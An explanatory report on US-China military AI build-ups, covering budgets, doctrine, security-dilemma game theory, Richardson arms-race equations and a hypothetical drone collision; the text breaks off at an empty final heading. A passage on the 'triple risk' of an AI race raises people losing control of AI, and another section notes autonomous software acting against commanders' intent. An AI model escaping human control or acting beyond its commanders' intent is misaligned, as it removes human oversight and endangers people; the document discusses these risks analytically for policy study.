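# Curbing military AI build-ups between rival states: proposed measures and why talks have stalled

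## Military AI build-ups and the terms needed to discuss them

By early December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to hold talks on artificial intelligence, to open a channel for AI incidents and, according to the United States, to keep humans involved in any major military action. But no agreement between them limits the number or kind of AI-enabled weapons either may build, or the computing power either may devote to its forces. Both are expanding their military AI, partly because each fears what the other is building. A *military AI build-up* is a state's expansion of its AI-enabled weapons, its command systems, and the data and computing power that support them.

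The commitments date from two meetings. One of them, Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in late September, produced the dialogue and the incident channel, and the Chinese side confirmed both in a short Xinhua bulletin, *Urgent* (2026). The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese State Council called them the AI Dialogue, but the two texts, which appear together in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are otherwise almost identical. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's substitute for "artificial intelligence", though AI researchers normally use the term for something much narrower, a system that far outperforms people at nearly everything. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy noted in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (2026) that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

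The commitment on human involvement came out of the Shenzhen meeting of 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the only detailed version on television the next day, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account is vaguer. In *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, Xiong (2026) reported that Xi called for AI to always remain under human control, with no mention of military decisions.

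### What a build-up consists of

The most visible part of a military AI build-up is vehicles and munitions, such as drones for air, land and sea, and missiles with software that helps them navigate or find a target. Many of these still need a pilot. An *autonomous weapon*, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action, so a remotely flown quadcopter does not qualify. Defence budgets tend to sort equipment by whether it carries people rather than by how autonomous it is, so their figures for uncrewed equipment can include weapons that are not autonomous.

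Targeting and decision-support software is harder to see, because satellites cannot photograph it, and may already matter more. Wang (2026), in *Could military AI use be on the agenda*, reported that American forces used AI more extensively in the 2026 war with Iran than in any earlier conflict. One system, Palantir's Maven Smart System, collected and analysed data from many sources and recommended possible operations. Such software does not fire weapons itself, but it shortens the time between spotting a target and striking it.

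Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University argued in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) that advanced AI lowers the barriers to sophisticated cyberattacks and speeds up the automated search for vulnerabilities. Attackers can also use this kind of system to confuse a rival's public or leaders with forged audio and video.

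Military AI depends on models, data and *compute*, the computing power used to train or run AI systems, which analysts usually count in chips or arithmetic operations. Data is the least discussed of the three and perhaps the most specifically military. A general-purpose model will have been trained on millions of photographs of cars but far fewer radar returns from a particular class of frigate, and armed forces have to collect those themselves.

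In *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications* (2026), Qi Haotian of Peking University sorts the uses of military AI by level of war. On the battlefield, AI speeds up intelligence processing and lets unmanned systems act more independently. Across a whole theatre, it combines information from different services and helps commanders allocate fire. At the strategic level, it affects nuclear deterrence, since better reconnaissance might let the stronger side find and strike the other's nuclear forces. Qi argues that AI at this level is spread across many nodes in large systems of people and machines, rather than confined to a few identifiable tools, which makes it hard to list or count.

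*U.S.-China Competition and Military AI* (2023), from the Washington think tank CNAS, sets out five ways military AI could raise the risk of war between the two countries. One is uncrewed autonomous systems, and another is a series of modest improvements that together give China a military edge. On that view, a build-up could shift the military balance without any single new weapon for a rival to object to.

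Civilian AI development serves different customers from military development but uses many of the same inputs. In 2023 CNAS judged that the major advances had so far come largely in the civilian sector. The chips, data centres, engineers and often the underlying model for a military system can come from the commercial side. The system also needs classified data, connections to weapons and radios, and testing against an enemy's jamming and deception. China has an explicit policy of combining civilian and military development, known as military-civil fusion, which its leaders present as an advantage over the United States. The United States relies more on contracts with companies, as in Maven. Because both uses share the same hardware, one can roughly estimate how much computing power a country's armed forces could use from its stock of chips, but not how much they actually use.

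### American programmes and budgets

In April 2026 the Pentagon presented its budget request for fiscal year 2027, which runs from October 2026 to September 2027. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) gave the amount for drones and counter-drone technology as $75 billion. DefenseScoop (2026) put it at more than $70 billion, citing two senior officials who called it the Pentagon's largest investment in these technologies to date. Most of the money was for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which took over from Replicator, an earlier effort to field cheap drones in large numbers. The Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for the group, about 240 times the $225.9 million it had the year before.

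That multiple overstates the growth. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request "consolidates and expands" oversight of all unmanned efforts, from procurement to training and sustainment, and put the sum at $53.6 billion. Other offices would presumably have held some of that money under the old arrangement. The sum also doesn't measure AI spending. It covers remotely piloted drones as well as autonomous ones, and maintenance as well as software, but may exclude systems like Maven that have no vehicle attached.

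A budget request is also only a proposal until Congress appropriates the money. The Pentagon requested $1.5 trillion in total, with $1.15 trillion to come through the ordinary annual process and $350 billion through reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass budget measures by simple majority. Most of the autonomous warfare money was in the reconciliation part, according to Breaking Defense (2026). In mid-October, two weeks into the fiscal year, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was still asking for $50 billion by that route for autonomous and robotic systems, according to *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (Oliverio, 2026).

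The drone programme might not shrink in proportion if Congress refused the money. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said in June that the department would then "make other trade-offs" against its most expensive conventional weapons (Freedberg, 2026, *Pentagon may 'sacrifice' traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*). Michael was arguing for the money, so he had a reason to sound determined. But by his account, Congress would decide how much the forces as a whole grow, and the shift towards cheap autonomous weapons would continue either way.

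Legislators have pushed in a similar direction. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends about $92 billion more than the discretionary request for a group of priorities that includes drones and counter-drone technology, munitions, shipbuilding and many others. The committee complained that one-time funding would not be enough. It also named Russia, Iran and North Korea as threats alongside China, which is a reason not to read the whole American increase as a response to China.

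A cautious planner in Beijing would prepare for the full $54.6 billion requested, though Congress may appropriate much less.

The organisational changes are more concrete than the money. Peniston (2026) reported in *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'* that Hegseth announced the new command on 30 September. It would be the military's twelfth combatant command, a headquarters that directs forces from several services in one region or for one function. Vincent (2026) obtained the plan that followed, a one-page memo of 30 November from the two officials in charge of the project, Owen West and Max Strasiser, and described it in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. West and Strasiser aim for initial operations by 1 October 2027 and want to send Trump a nominee for commander by 7 January.

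West and Strasiser described the mission as building and sustaining "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and "winning the cost exchange", which in practice means making an enemy spend more to stop a drone than the drone cost. A new combatant command needs authority from Congress, but they wrote that the secretary can delegate powers he already has if Congress doesn't grant it. The Army is meanwhile creating its own command for future and autonomous systems under a 1 October order, Scanlon (2026) reported in *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare*.

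### Chinese doctrine and the missing figures

China's military doctrine is public, but most of its accounts are not. The doctrine's central term is "intelligentization", or "intelligentised" warfare. In Chinese military writing, this stage follows mechanisation and then "informatisation", the spread of sensors and networks. CNAS described it as the integration of AI and other emerging technologies into the joint force to gain an edge on the United States. Xi has repeatedly called for it to go faster, according to Qi, and has set two dates for the People's Liberation Army: basic modernisation by 2035 and "world-class" status by the middle of the century. These goals cover the whole force and don't specify numbers of drones or other systems, so outsiders cannot use them to measure progress in AI.

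Doctrine is also a statement of intent, and forces often fall short of it. In 2023, CNAS thought that China's vision might not succeed and faced obstacles at home and abroad. Beijing repeatedly says that it does not seek an AI arms race. Qi, who is broadly sympathetic to the Chinese position, nonetheless wrote that neither country is willing to appear weak in this field.

China publishes no equivalent of the Pentagon's procurement request. It announces a total defence budget each year but does not break out spending on AI or unmanned systems, so any figure for Chinese military AI spending is an outside estimate. Analysts usually piece these estimates together from tender notices and company records, and the estimates miss whatever the armed forces buy in secret.

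Comparing an estimate of that kind with $54.6 billion would reveal little. The American figure is a request that covers a broad class of unmanned equipment and its upkeep, while the Chinese figure would be a partial count of purchases under some researcher's definition of AI. Under military-civil fusion, civilian firms and local governments may bear some of China's development costs, and American companies pay for much of the research behind the models that the Pentagon later licenses. Wages and component prices also differ, so the same sum buys different quantities in the two countries. Even a perfect conversion would measure effort, whereas rivals worry about capability. The public record does support the weaker claim that both governments have put AI near the centre of their plans to modernise their forces.

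### Basic terms

A *security dilemma* arises when steps one state takes for its own safety make a rival less safe and prompt a response. Suppose the United States improves its AI-assisted reconnaissance to get early warning of an attack on an ally. The same system might help it locate Chinese mobile missile launchers. China cannot be sure of the purpose, so it may build more launchers or hide them better. Qi warned that the two countries could "win the race but lose security". He also thought the term "security dilemma" was too kind to both countries, since each wants an advantage as well as protection.

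*Arms control* is agreed restraint on the numbers, types, development or use of weapons. In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. A binding promise to keep people in charge of certain military decisions would also be a form of arms control because it would restrain how weapons are used, even though it would not limit the size of any arsenal.

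A *confidence-building measure* is an exchange of information or a rule of behaviour that makes rival states less likely to misread each other. It doesn't cap forces, so it can fully succeed while both arsenals keep growing. At the September summit the two governments agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) described the memorandum as part of a set of incremental steps without a major breakthrough. The incident channel is also a confidence-building measure.

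*Verification* is how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. Under the 1987 treaty, inspectors from each side visited the other's missile bases and watched crews destroy the missiles. An inspector can measure a missile's length and its launcher, but software has no features that are as easy to check. In the collection by Xiao and colleagues, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua listed verification, a lack of trust and the sensitivity of the systems themselves among the things that complicate talks on AI and nuclear weapons.

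*Official dialogue*, or Track 1, means talks between governments. The first US-China meeting devoted to AI took place in Geneva in May 2024, and the SI Dialogue is its successor. *Unofficial dialogue*, or Track 2, brings together experts outside government, often including retired officers. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy and the Brookings Institution in Washington have held 14 rounds of these talks on AI and international security since October 2019. The participants cannot make binding commitments, but they have produced three reports on terminology. Officials have not settled which weapons besides nuclear ones should count as "strategic systems" that must stay under human control, and Sun has suggested that experts in unofficial talks take up the question.

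## How mutual suspicion drives a build-up

A build-up can begin even if neither side wants a war. Herz (1950) named this problem in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*. In his account, groups live side by side with no authority above them, and each worries that another might attack. Each acquires power to protect itself, which makes the others less secure and "compels them to prepare for the worst". No group can ever feel entirely safe, so the process has no obvious stopping point. Herz regarded the nuclear stand-off of his day as an extreme case of a problem as old as human society.

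Mutual suspicion does not push most neighbouring states into a permanent arms race. To explain why, Jervis (1978) argues in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that the dilemma is most severe when governments cannot judge each other's intentions, when attacking is easier than defending, and when nobody can tell a defensive weapon from an offensive one. AI makes both intentions and weapons harder to judge, but the evidence that it favours attackers is weaker.

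### Unknown intentions

A government can count its rival's ships but has to guess how the rival intends to use them. Even a correct guess can become outdated when a new leader takes over, because leaders cannot bind their successors. An American planner who felt sure that Xi would never use force would still have to consider what the next Chinese leader might do with the same weapons, and Chinese planners have to consider the same about whoever follows Trump.

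Governments also tend to forget how they look to their rivals. At a Senate hearing on the NATO treaty in 1949, Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed that a nation had no cause to fear the treaty unless it was planning aggression. By that logic, any Soviet complaint was evidence that the Soviets were planning aggression. Jervis used this exchange to show that the security dilemma gets worse when leaders don't understand it. They think their own peaceful aims are obvious, so they read a rival's precautions as a threat and respond with more arms.

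AI tells outsiders less about a state's military plans than most military technology does, because so much of it is general-purpose. Jervis noted that a new railway alarms a neighbour more when it has no commercial value, since only an army could then want it. A large data centre nearly always has a commercial use, so a Chinese analyst looking at one in Texas can't infer much about American military plans or rule much out.

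### Whether AI favours the attacker

Jervis split the balance between offence and defence into questions of cost and timing. On cost, he asked whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack. If it can spend less, each response is smaller than the spending that prompted it, and the build-up settles down. Planners at the Pentagon's Autonomous Warfare Command mean much the same thing by "winning the cost exchange".

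The low price of drones doesn't settle whether that exchange favours the attacker or the defender. An invader could send swarms of drones to exhaust the other side's air defences, and a defender could use drones to sink landing ships. Jervis was unable to reach a firm judgment on a similar question after the Arab-Israeli war of 1973. Missiles costing $20,000 had seemed to make half-million-dollar tanks a poor investment, which would favour defenders, but further study of the war left that in doubt.

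In a crisis, if striking first gives a large advantage, both sides may feel pressure to attack even though neither wanted a war. The case that AI adds to this pressure is strongest for cyberattacks. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that an attacker needs to find only one weakness, that many organisations neglect basic security, and that an automated attack could take minutes instead of weeks, leaving people no time to respond. But the same software can help defenders find and repair flaws. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the effect of such tools on the balance between attack and defence as sometimes unpredictable, which seems about right.

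The stakes are higher with nuclear weapons. Jervis thought they had much the same effect as a strong defence, because a state that can always retaliate has little need to match its rival's arsenal. He stressed submarine-launched missiles. One side's missile submarines are of little use for finding the other's, so each side can decide how many it needs regardless of how many the other has. This works only while submarines stay hidden. If AI could analyse enough sonar and satellite data to find them, or to track mobile launchers on land, much of that stability would be lost. Qi describes the result as a temptation for the stronger side and a "use it or lose it" dilemma for the weaker one.

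Nobody outside the two governments knows how close either is to that capability, but mistaken beliefs can do damage too. Before 1914, European general staffs thought that the offence had a large advantage, so they planned to mobilise and attack quickly. They discovered their mistake only after the war had started, when trenches and machine guns favoured the defence. If American and Chinese commanders came to believe that AI gives an advantage to whoever strikes first, they might also plan to attack quickly, whether or not the belief was correct.

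### Telling defensive AI from offensive AI

Jervis thought the security dilemma would nearly disappear if states could tell defensive forces from offensive ones. States that wanted only to keep what they had could then arm without frightening others, and could recognise each other as peaceful. An aggressor would reveal its aims by buying offensive forces.

Diplomats spent much of the disarmament talks between the world wars trying to separate offensive weapons from defensive ones. Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish statesman, thought this was hopeless because a weapon was offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at". Sir John Simon, the British foreign secretary, replied that there could still be clear cases of each, even without a fine line between them. Most delegations agreed that heavy tanks and mobile heavy guns were especially useful to an attacker.

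Some AI-enabled hardware passes Simon's test. A fixed, short-range gun that uses AI to track and shoot down drones can't carry out an invasion, although it could protect an invading force, as Egypt's air defences did in 1973. Software mostly fails the test. A model that picks out warships in radar images does the same job for a coastal battery as for a fleet about to attack.

Rivals also cannot see each other's military software. Horowitz and Scharre (2021), in CNAS's *AI and International Stability*, warned that as military capability moved into software, governments would find it harder to judge relative strength and could miscalculate. They added that AI used for intelligence might instead make a rival's forces easier to see. The net effect could differ by country, depending on which side has more sensors and which hides its forces better.

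Jervis expected the purchase of offensive weapons to give warning because it takes time and is hard to disguise. But a software update could quickly turn a fleet of remotely piloted drones into autonomous weapons, with no new factory for a satellite to photograph. Rivals would still get some warning, because the drones have to be manufactured and a careful military would test the new software for months. They would see how large the force was going to be but might miss the change in what it could do.

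Jervis combined the two variables to describe four possible worlds. In the worst, attack has the advantage and nobody can tell offensive arms from defensive ones, which reminded him of Europe before 1914. He thought most of history had been milder, because defence was easier even though the arms were just as hard to tell apart. Military AI clearly belongs in one of these two worlds, but the evidence doesn't yet show which.

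### How much trust restraint requires

Jervis illustrated the problem of trust with the Stag Hunt, a story from Rousseau. Hunters who work together catch a stag and eat well, but if one of them runs off after a rabbit, the others go hungry. They would all rather have the stag, yet they may all end up chasing rabbits because none of them can be sure the others will stay.

Suppose two states must each decide whether to restrain or build up their military AI. The table shows the payoff to one of them. The numbers are invented, but they follow the order Jervis gave for the Stag Hunt.

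| | Rival restrains | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 4 | 0 |
| **Build** | 3 | 2 |

Let p be the probability that the rival restrains. On average, restraint is worth 4p and building is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Restraint is at least as good as building only if 4p is at least 2 + p, or p is at least 2/3. Compared with building, a state that restrains gains 1 if its rival also restrains and loses 2 if its rival builds, so it needs odds of at least two to one that the rival will restrain.

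That requires a lot of trust between Washington and Beijing. If American officials see an 80% chance that China prefers mutual restraint, and an 80% chance that a China with this preference would hold back, the overall chance of restraint is 64%, assuming that a China without the preference would always build. That is too low to justify holding back, so even officials who think fairly well of China would build. Chinese officials making the same calculation would build too, and each side would then take the other's decision as proof that it was right to be suspicious.

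Early warning makes restraint less risky. If a state that had restrained could spot its rival's build-up in time to partly catch up, the payoff from restraining alone might rise from 0 to 1. The expected payoff from restraint would then be 1 + 3p, and the threshold would fall to 1/2. Jervis thought fear of exploitation drove the dilemma more strongly than anything else, so he valued inspection, even though it can't show what a rival will want in ten years.

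Trust doesn't always help. Suppose building alone is worth 5, because a lead in military AI would let a state get its way in important disputes, and restraining alone is again worth 0. Building is then worth 2 + 3p, which is more than the 4p from restraint whatever the value of p. Even a state that was certain of its rival's restraint would build to take advantage of it. This version of the game is the Prisoner's Dilemma.

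Even then, the two states can avoid a build-up if they face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose each holds back as long as the other does, but builds in every later round once it catches the other cheating. A state that cheats earns 5 in one round and 2 in every later round, instead of a steady 4. Both will keep holding back if each values the next round at least a third as much as the present one. But this assumes that each state immediately sees what the other has done. If cheating goes unnoticed for three rounds, the threshold rises from 0.33 to about 0.69. Such delays are more likely with software because rivals cannot see it.

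Officials also have to consider mutual restraint before they can choose it. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about a proposed railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author considered what would happen if Britain built a railway, if Russia did, and if both did, but he did not mention the possibility that neither would, and he concluded that Britain should build.

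### Richardson's equations

The game above compresses a build-up into a choice between two policies. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker who served with an ambulance unit in the First World War, treated it as a process that unfolds over time. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, gives his equations as follows:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

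Here x and y are the two countries' levels of arms, and the left-hand sides are the rates at which those levels change. The coefficients k and l measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms. Richardson called a and b "fatigue", meaning how much a country's own military burden slows further growth. He called g and h "grievance", meaning the drive to arm that would remain even if the rival had no weapons.

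If two identical countries each have a baseline drive of 3 and fatigue of 0.8, their arms stop growing when each has 3/(0.8 − k), where k is how strongly each reacts to the other. With no reaction, each settles at 3.75. With a k of 0.5 each settles at 10, and with 0.7 each settles at 30. Raising k by 40%, from 0.5 to 0.7, therefore triples their arms, even though neither country starts out more hostile. Once k reaches 0.8, reaction cancels out fatigue and the build-up never stops.

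The higher equilibrium also takes three times as long to approach, because the gap closes at a rate of 0.1 per unit of time instead of 0.3. An observer halfway through would struggle to tell whether the build-up will level off.

Overestimating a rival's arms has the same effect as reacting to them more strongly. If both countries overestimate each other's arms by 20%, a reaction strength of 0.5 works like 0.6, and the equilibrium rises from 10 to 15. At a reaction strength of 0.7, the same error raises the effective strength to 0.84, which is too high for any equilibrium to exist. A stable rivalry could therefore in principle become unstable when software hides capability and cautious analysts round their estimates up.

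These calculations use imaginary countries, and the equations in their basic form include no strategy, no explicit limit on budgets and no decision to go to war. Richardson himself described them as "what people would do if they did not stop to think". Smith adds that they don't specify what x and y measure. Military spending is the usual choice, but it measures effort rather than capability, and there is no reliable series of spending figures for Chinese military AI.

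Two countries' arms can grow together for reasons other than mutual suspicion. Richardson took the rapid growth of European military budgets between 1908 and 1914 as support for his model, but budgets can also rise together because each country has a defence industry that wants contracts, or because both are responding to a third country. The American increase may partly have such causes, since Senate appropriators did not tie it to China alone.

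Smith concludes that researchers have found only limited evidence of stable equations of this kind in real data. India and Pakistan looked like one of the better cases, with a fairly steady action-reaction pattern from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern seems to have broken down around the time both went nuclear. The model is more useful for showing how a spiral could work than for predicting how large one will get.

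Military AI may also violate an assumption in the equations. Smith cites work by Dagobert Brito and Michael Intriligator on technologies with increasing returns, where each addition to a force is worth more than the one before. Rivals may then have several possible equilibria, and an agreement could move them from one with high levels of arms to one with low levels. AI might have increasing returns, since a model is expensive to train but very cheap to copy. If it does, a limit could have lasting effects, but the leading country would also have more reason to press its advantage.

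### Whether this is an arms race

Horowitz and Scharre wrote in January 2021 that concerns about an "AI arms race" were overblown. They pointed out that AI is a general-purpose technology, more like computers or the internal combustion engine than a missile. Military spending on it was still modest, and armed forces seemed to them to be adopting it like any other new information technology.

The point about spending no longer holds for the United States, and it would be odd to call American adoption of military AI routine after the Pentagon's latest budget request and the war with Iran. But AI is still a general-purpose technology, and the term "arms race" still misleads people who picture two countries stockpiling the same weapon.

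The term "arms race" implies that rivalry causes the build-up, which is harder to check. Smith defines arms races as enduring rivalries between hostile powers that "prompt competitive acquisition of military capability", so each side's purchases have to respond to the other's. Qi thinks they do. He writes that each side often perceives the other's new deployments as pressure and devotes equal or greater resources to catching up. That is a plausible reading by a well-placed scholar, but he offers no evidence that specific purchases were responses to the other side's, and any army that has watched recent wars would want drones whatever its main rival was doing. "Arms race" is a fair description of how the two governments behave and talk, as long as it isn't taken to mean that rivalry explains the whole increase.

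Horowitz and Scharre were more worried about a "race to the bottom" on safety. Even if total spending stays flat, a military that fears its rival will field a system first may cut testing short, and its rival may do the same for the same reason. Their example is Germany in the Second World War, which moved money from proven weapons to jet engines, ballistic missiles and helicopters, none of which matured until after the war.

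### Fear or a real conflict of aims

Two countries in an arms race may not be driven by fear. In its pure form, the security dilemma involves two states that would both be content with the status quo. If one state wants something the other will fight to keep, reassurance won't solve the problem and may make it worse. Jervis, a leading theorist of the dilemma, warned about this. British leaders in the 1930s treated Hitler as insecure rather than aggressive, believing that his grievances were limited and legitimate.

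In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua (2025) applied Herz's account to the AI rivalry between the United States and China, and treated fear as its main cause. She wrote that American officials saw China's industrial policy and Belt and Road investments as a challenge to American leadership, and responded with export controls and investment screening in the name of national security. China, she wrote, saw these measures as an effort to contain it and deny it legitimate progress. In her view, rebuilding basic trust is the only viable way forward.

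The American scholar Emma Ashford made a similar argument in *Build Cooperation Cycles, Not Security Spirals* (Atlantic Council, 2021). She argued that Washington had too readily assumed that China was "revisionist", or wanted to overturn existing borders or rules. China's intentions were largely unknown, she wrote, and military pressure could create the hostility it was meant to deter. In 2019 American warships sailed through the Taiwan Strait nine times, while China held more and more air exercises near Taiwan.

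Michèle Flournoy, a former Pentagon official whom Ashford quotes and disagrees with, thought instead that war would become more likely if China's leaders grew confident in their own forces and doubted American capability and resolve. In her view, a pause in American military AI would send the wrong signal. Qi thinks each country wants an advantage as well as protection, which also suggests that fear alone doesn't explain the build-up.

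Statements from both sides partly support him. The Trump administration has said that it seeks "global AI dominance". Victor Gao, vice-president of a Beijing think tank, told a conference in Malaysia that China "will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance", according to *AI becomes the new arms race* (2026). But Gao doesn't speak for the government, and a refusal to be dominated could come from fear, so his remark is weaker evidence of Chinese aims than its tone suggests.

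Taiwan is the clearest case of a real conflict. Beijing claims the island and has not ruled out taking it by force, while the United States has long armed Taiwan and opposed a forcible takeover. Better information about each other's AI would not remove that disagreement. The disagreement also undermines the distinction between offensive and defensive weapons. Sea drones that could sink an invasion fleet are defensive if the aim is to protect Taiwan's separate status, but a government that regards the island as its own territory sees them as a foreign obstacle to reunification.

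Fear still makes the conflict worse. Jervis observed that a state with distant commitments often has to prepare to fight close to its rival's territory, which looks threatening even if the state's aims are limited. After the United States took the Philippines, neither it nor Japan could secure its own territories without weakening the other's defences. American forces able to defend Taiwan would have to operate close to the Chinese coast, and Chinese planners can't assume they would stop there.

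In terms of the earlier game, people who stress fear think building alone is worth 3, and people who stress conflicting aims think it is worth 5. Each group could be right about a different part of the build-up. Neither government gains from an accidental nuclear launch or a battle that starts by mistake, so better information should help there. Around Taiwan, each government might well prefer a clear lead to mutual restraint. The mixed record of past reassurance fits this view. According to Ashford, a 2015 agreement to stop cyber theft of commercial secrets had some success, but only one of the four high-level dialogues that Trump and Xi agreed on in 2017 met in 2018, and all four had effectively ended by 2019.

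### War and the "triple risk" of an AI race

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) extend the argument to a more extreme contest, a race to build artificial general intelligence, which would match capable people at most mental tasks, and then superintelligence. In their October paper, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, they warn the United States of three dangers: it could lose the race, the race could start a war, or people could lose control of the AI altogether.

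One argument is that an AI race would hasten the automation of warfare and leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. A country that was falling behind might even automate nuclear launch decisions, a step with a precedent in the Soviet "dead hand" system. AI is also hard to count, and existing tests of its abilities are often inaccurate, so two governments could both enter a war expecting to win. One of them might not know that its rival had already broken into its networks.

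Finally, if AI began to improve itself very quickly, one state might soon gain a decisive lead, and its rival might attack to prevent this. Rendall and colleagues acknowledge several objections. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not destroy the rival's programme, and both leading countries have nuclear weapons. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from a superintelligent opponent. Still, they note that the United States ran a serious risk of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis to stop a rival from gaining an advantage.

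The points about speed and uncertainty are the most convincing, and they don't depend on superintelligence. Ordinary targeting software and cyber tools could produce both effects. But uncertainty can also make leaders cautious. Jervis thought most statesmen know that war sets off events they can't predict or control, and are likely to hesitate even when a quick victory seems very likely.

The argument for preventive war is weaker, partly because it conflicts with the argument about uncertainty. A government has to see a decisive shift coming before it can attack to prevent it. If AI capabilities are as hard to measure as Rendall and colleagues say, a rival could miss the shift altogether or imagine one that wasn't happening. War over a false alarm therefore seems at least as plausible as war over a real breakthrough.

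Taiwan's factories produce a large share of the world's advanced chips, so an AI race would raise the value of an island the United States and China might already fight over. This could make war more likely, but it could also discourage it, since an invasion might wreck the factories and both countries would feel the loss.

Rendall and colleagues also argue that China does not yet appear to be racing towards superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they trace most of the talk of a race to American companies and officials. If the talk continues, they think, China may feel compelled to join in, and a rumour would then have triggered Herz's mechanism. Their evidence is mostly about public behaviour, as they acknowledge. It also concerns superintelligence, and China could be competing hard in drones and command software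 without pursuing that goal.

The danger of losing control could in theory make restraint easier. If leaders believed that a race would end in a disaster worse than losing, the payoff when both build might fall from 2 to −1. With the other payoffs unchanged, restraint would be the better choice whatever the rival did. If the payoff for building alone were 5, however, the game would become Chicken, where each side wants to look committed to racing so that the other gives way. Leaders also may not rank the outcomes this way. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Aleksandr Wang that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative was falling behind.

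Some steps make sense even when rivals don't trust each other. During the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because a Soviet accident would have endangered Americans too. Rendall and colleagues want governments to share AI safety research for the same reason. *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026), from the University of Technology Sydney, likewise holds that the United States has a security interest in AI safety that doesn't depend on trusting China or slowing its own development. Such sharing could prevent some accidents, but both countries could still continue their build-ups.

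## Incidents between AI-enabled forces and the channels meant to contain them

Two states can keep building up their forces and still want to stop an accident from turning into a battle. Uncrewed vehicles create more chances for such accidents. By 2021, according to Horowitz and Scharre's CNAS paper, military drones had figured in escalatory incidents in the East China Sea, the South China Sea, Syria and the Strait of Hormuz. In December 2016, for example, a Chinese naval crew seized an American underwater drone in the South China Sea while the ship that had launched it was trying to retrieve it. China returned the drone five days later.

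### A collision near a disputed reef

Suppose an American uncrewed patrol boat and a Chinese one are heading towards each other at night, near a reef that China and an American ally both claim. Each is doing 20 knots, so the gap closes at 40 knots. If they detect each other by radar at four nautical miles, they have six minutes. The usual rule is that ships meeting head-on both turn right. The American boat does so, but the Chinese boat's software classifies the turn as an attempt to get past to the reef and steers to block it. At half a mile, 45 seconds remain. An operator who is watching several boats over a satellite link may not work out what is happening in that time.

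After the impact, the American operator has lost the signal and is left with a radar track and a few seconds of video. This evidence would look the same whether Beijing ordered the ramming, the software failed, a jammer fed the boat a false position, or a local commander had set the boat to behave more aggressively than his superiors wanted. Horowitz and Scharre add that the software may have worked exactly as its programmers intended and still done something no commander would have wanted in that situation. The Chinese officer has the same difficulty explaining what the American boat did.

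Human crews also exceed their orders, and rivals have always had to guess whether a captain was acting on instructions. But a captain can follow guidance such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war". Horowitz and Scharre thought no AI system of 2021 could understand such guidance. Today's language models can explain what it means, but it is much less clear that software on a patrol boat would apply it sensibly with 45 seconds left.

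Suppose, using invented numbers, that American analysts expected one in ten such encounters to involve an order to ram. Suppose also that the boats collide 80% of the time when there is an order and 5% of the time when there is not. After a collision, the chance that somebody ordered it would rise from 10% to 64%.

Suppose a Chinese officer then calls to say the collision was an accident. He would make that call 90% of the time after a real accident, but he might also make it half the time after a deliberate ramming, so the call lowers the Americans' estimated probability that the collision was deliberate only from 64% to about 50%. If he also did something that a state intent on ramming would do only one time in ten, such as pulling back his other boats, the estimate would fall to about 16%. If nobody called, it would rise to 90%, assuming silence is unusual. If Chinese officers seldom call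 whatever has happened, the Americans learn nothing from silence and their estimate stays at 64%.

How quickly each side must respond depends on what else is nearby. Other armed boats might have standing instructions to return fire. Horowitz and Scharre suggest that a country could announce such a policy in advance ("If you fire at our autonomous ship... it will fire back defensively"), and that the result could be stable if every country's systems never fired first. But a programmer would have to define what counts as an attack, and a collision at 40 knots might well qualify. In that case the next decision would come within seconds, and a commander who had lost the communications link to the boats could not call them off.

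If no armed boats are in the area, the commanders have more time. Both will want the wreckage, since each boat carries software and sensors that the other side would want to examine. A crewed ship 40 nautical miles away can arrive in two hours, and people can die once two crewed ships are competing for the wreck. A call between the two militaries therefore matters most in the first two hours. Political leaders may have until the video reaches the morning news.

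The absence of crews also makes it easier to back down. When Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone in June 2019, Trump called off a retaliatory strike and said the expected deaths would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. But a government that expects such restraint may take more risks with its drones, and there have been too few such incidents to tell which effect is larger.

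### What escalation games have found

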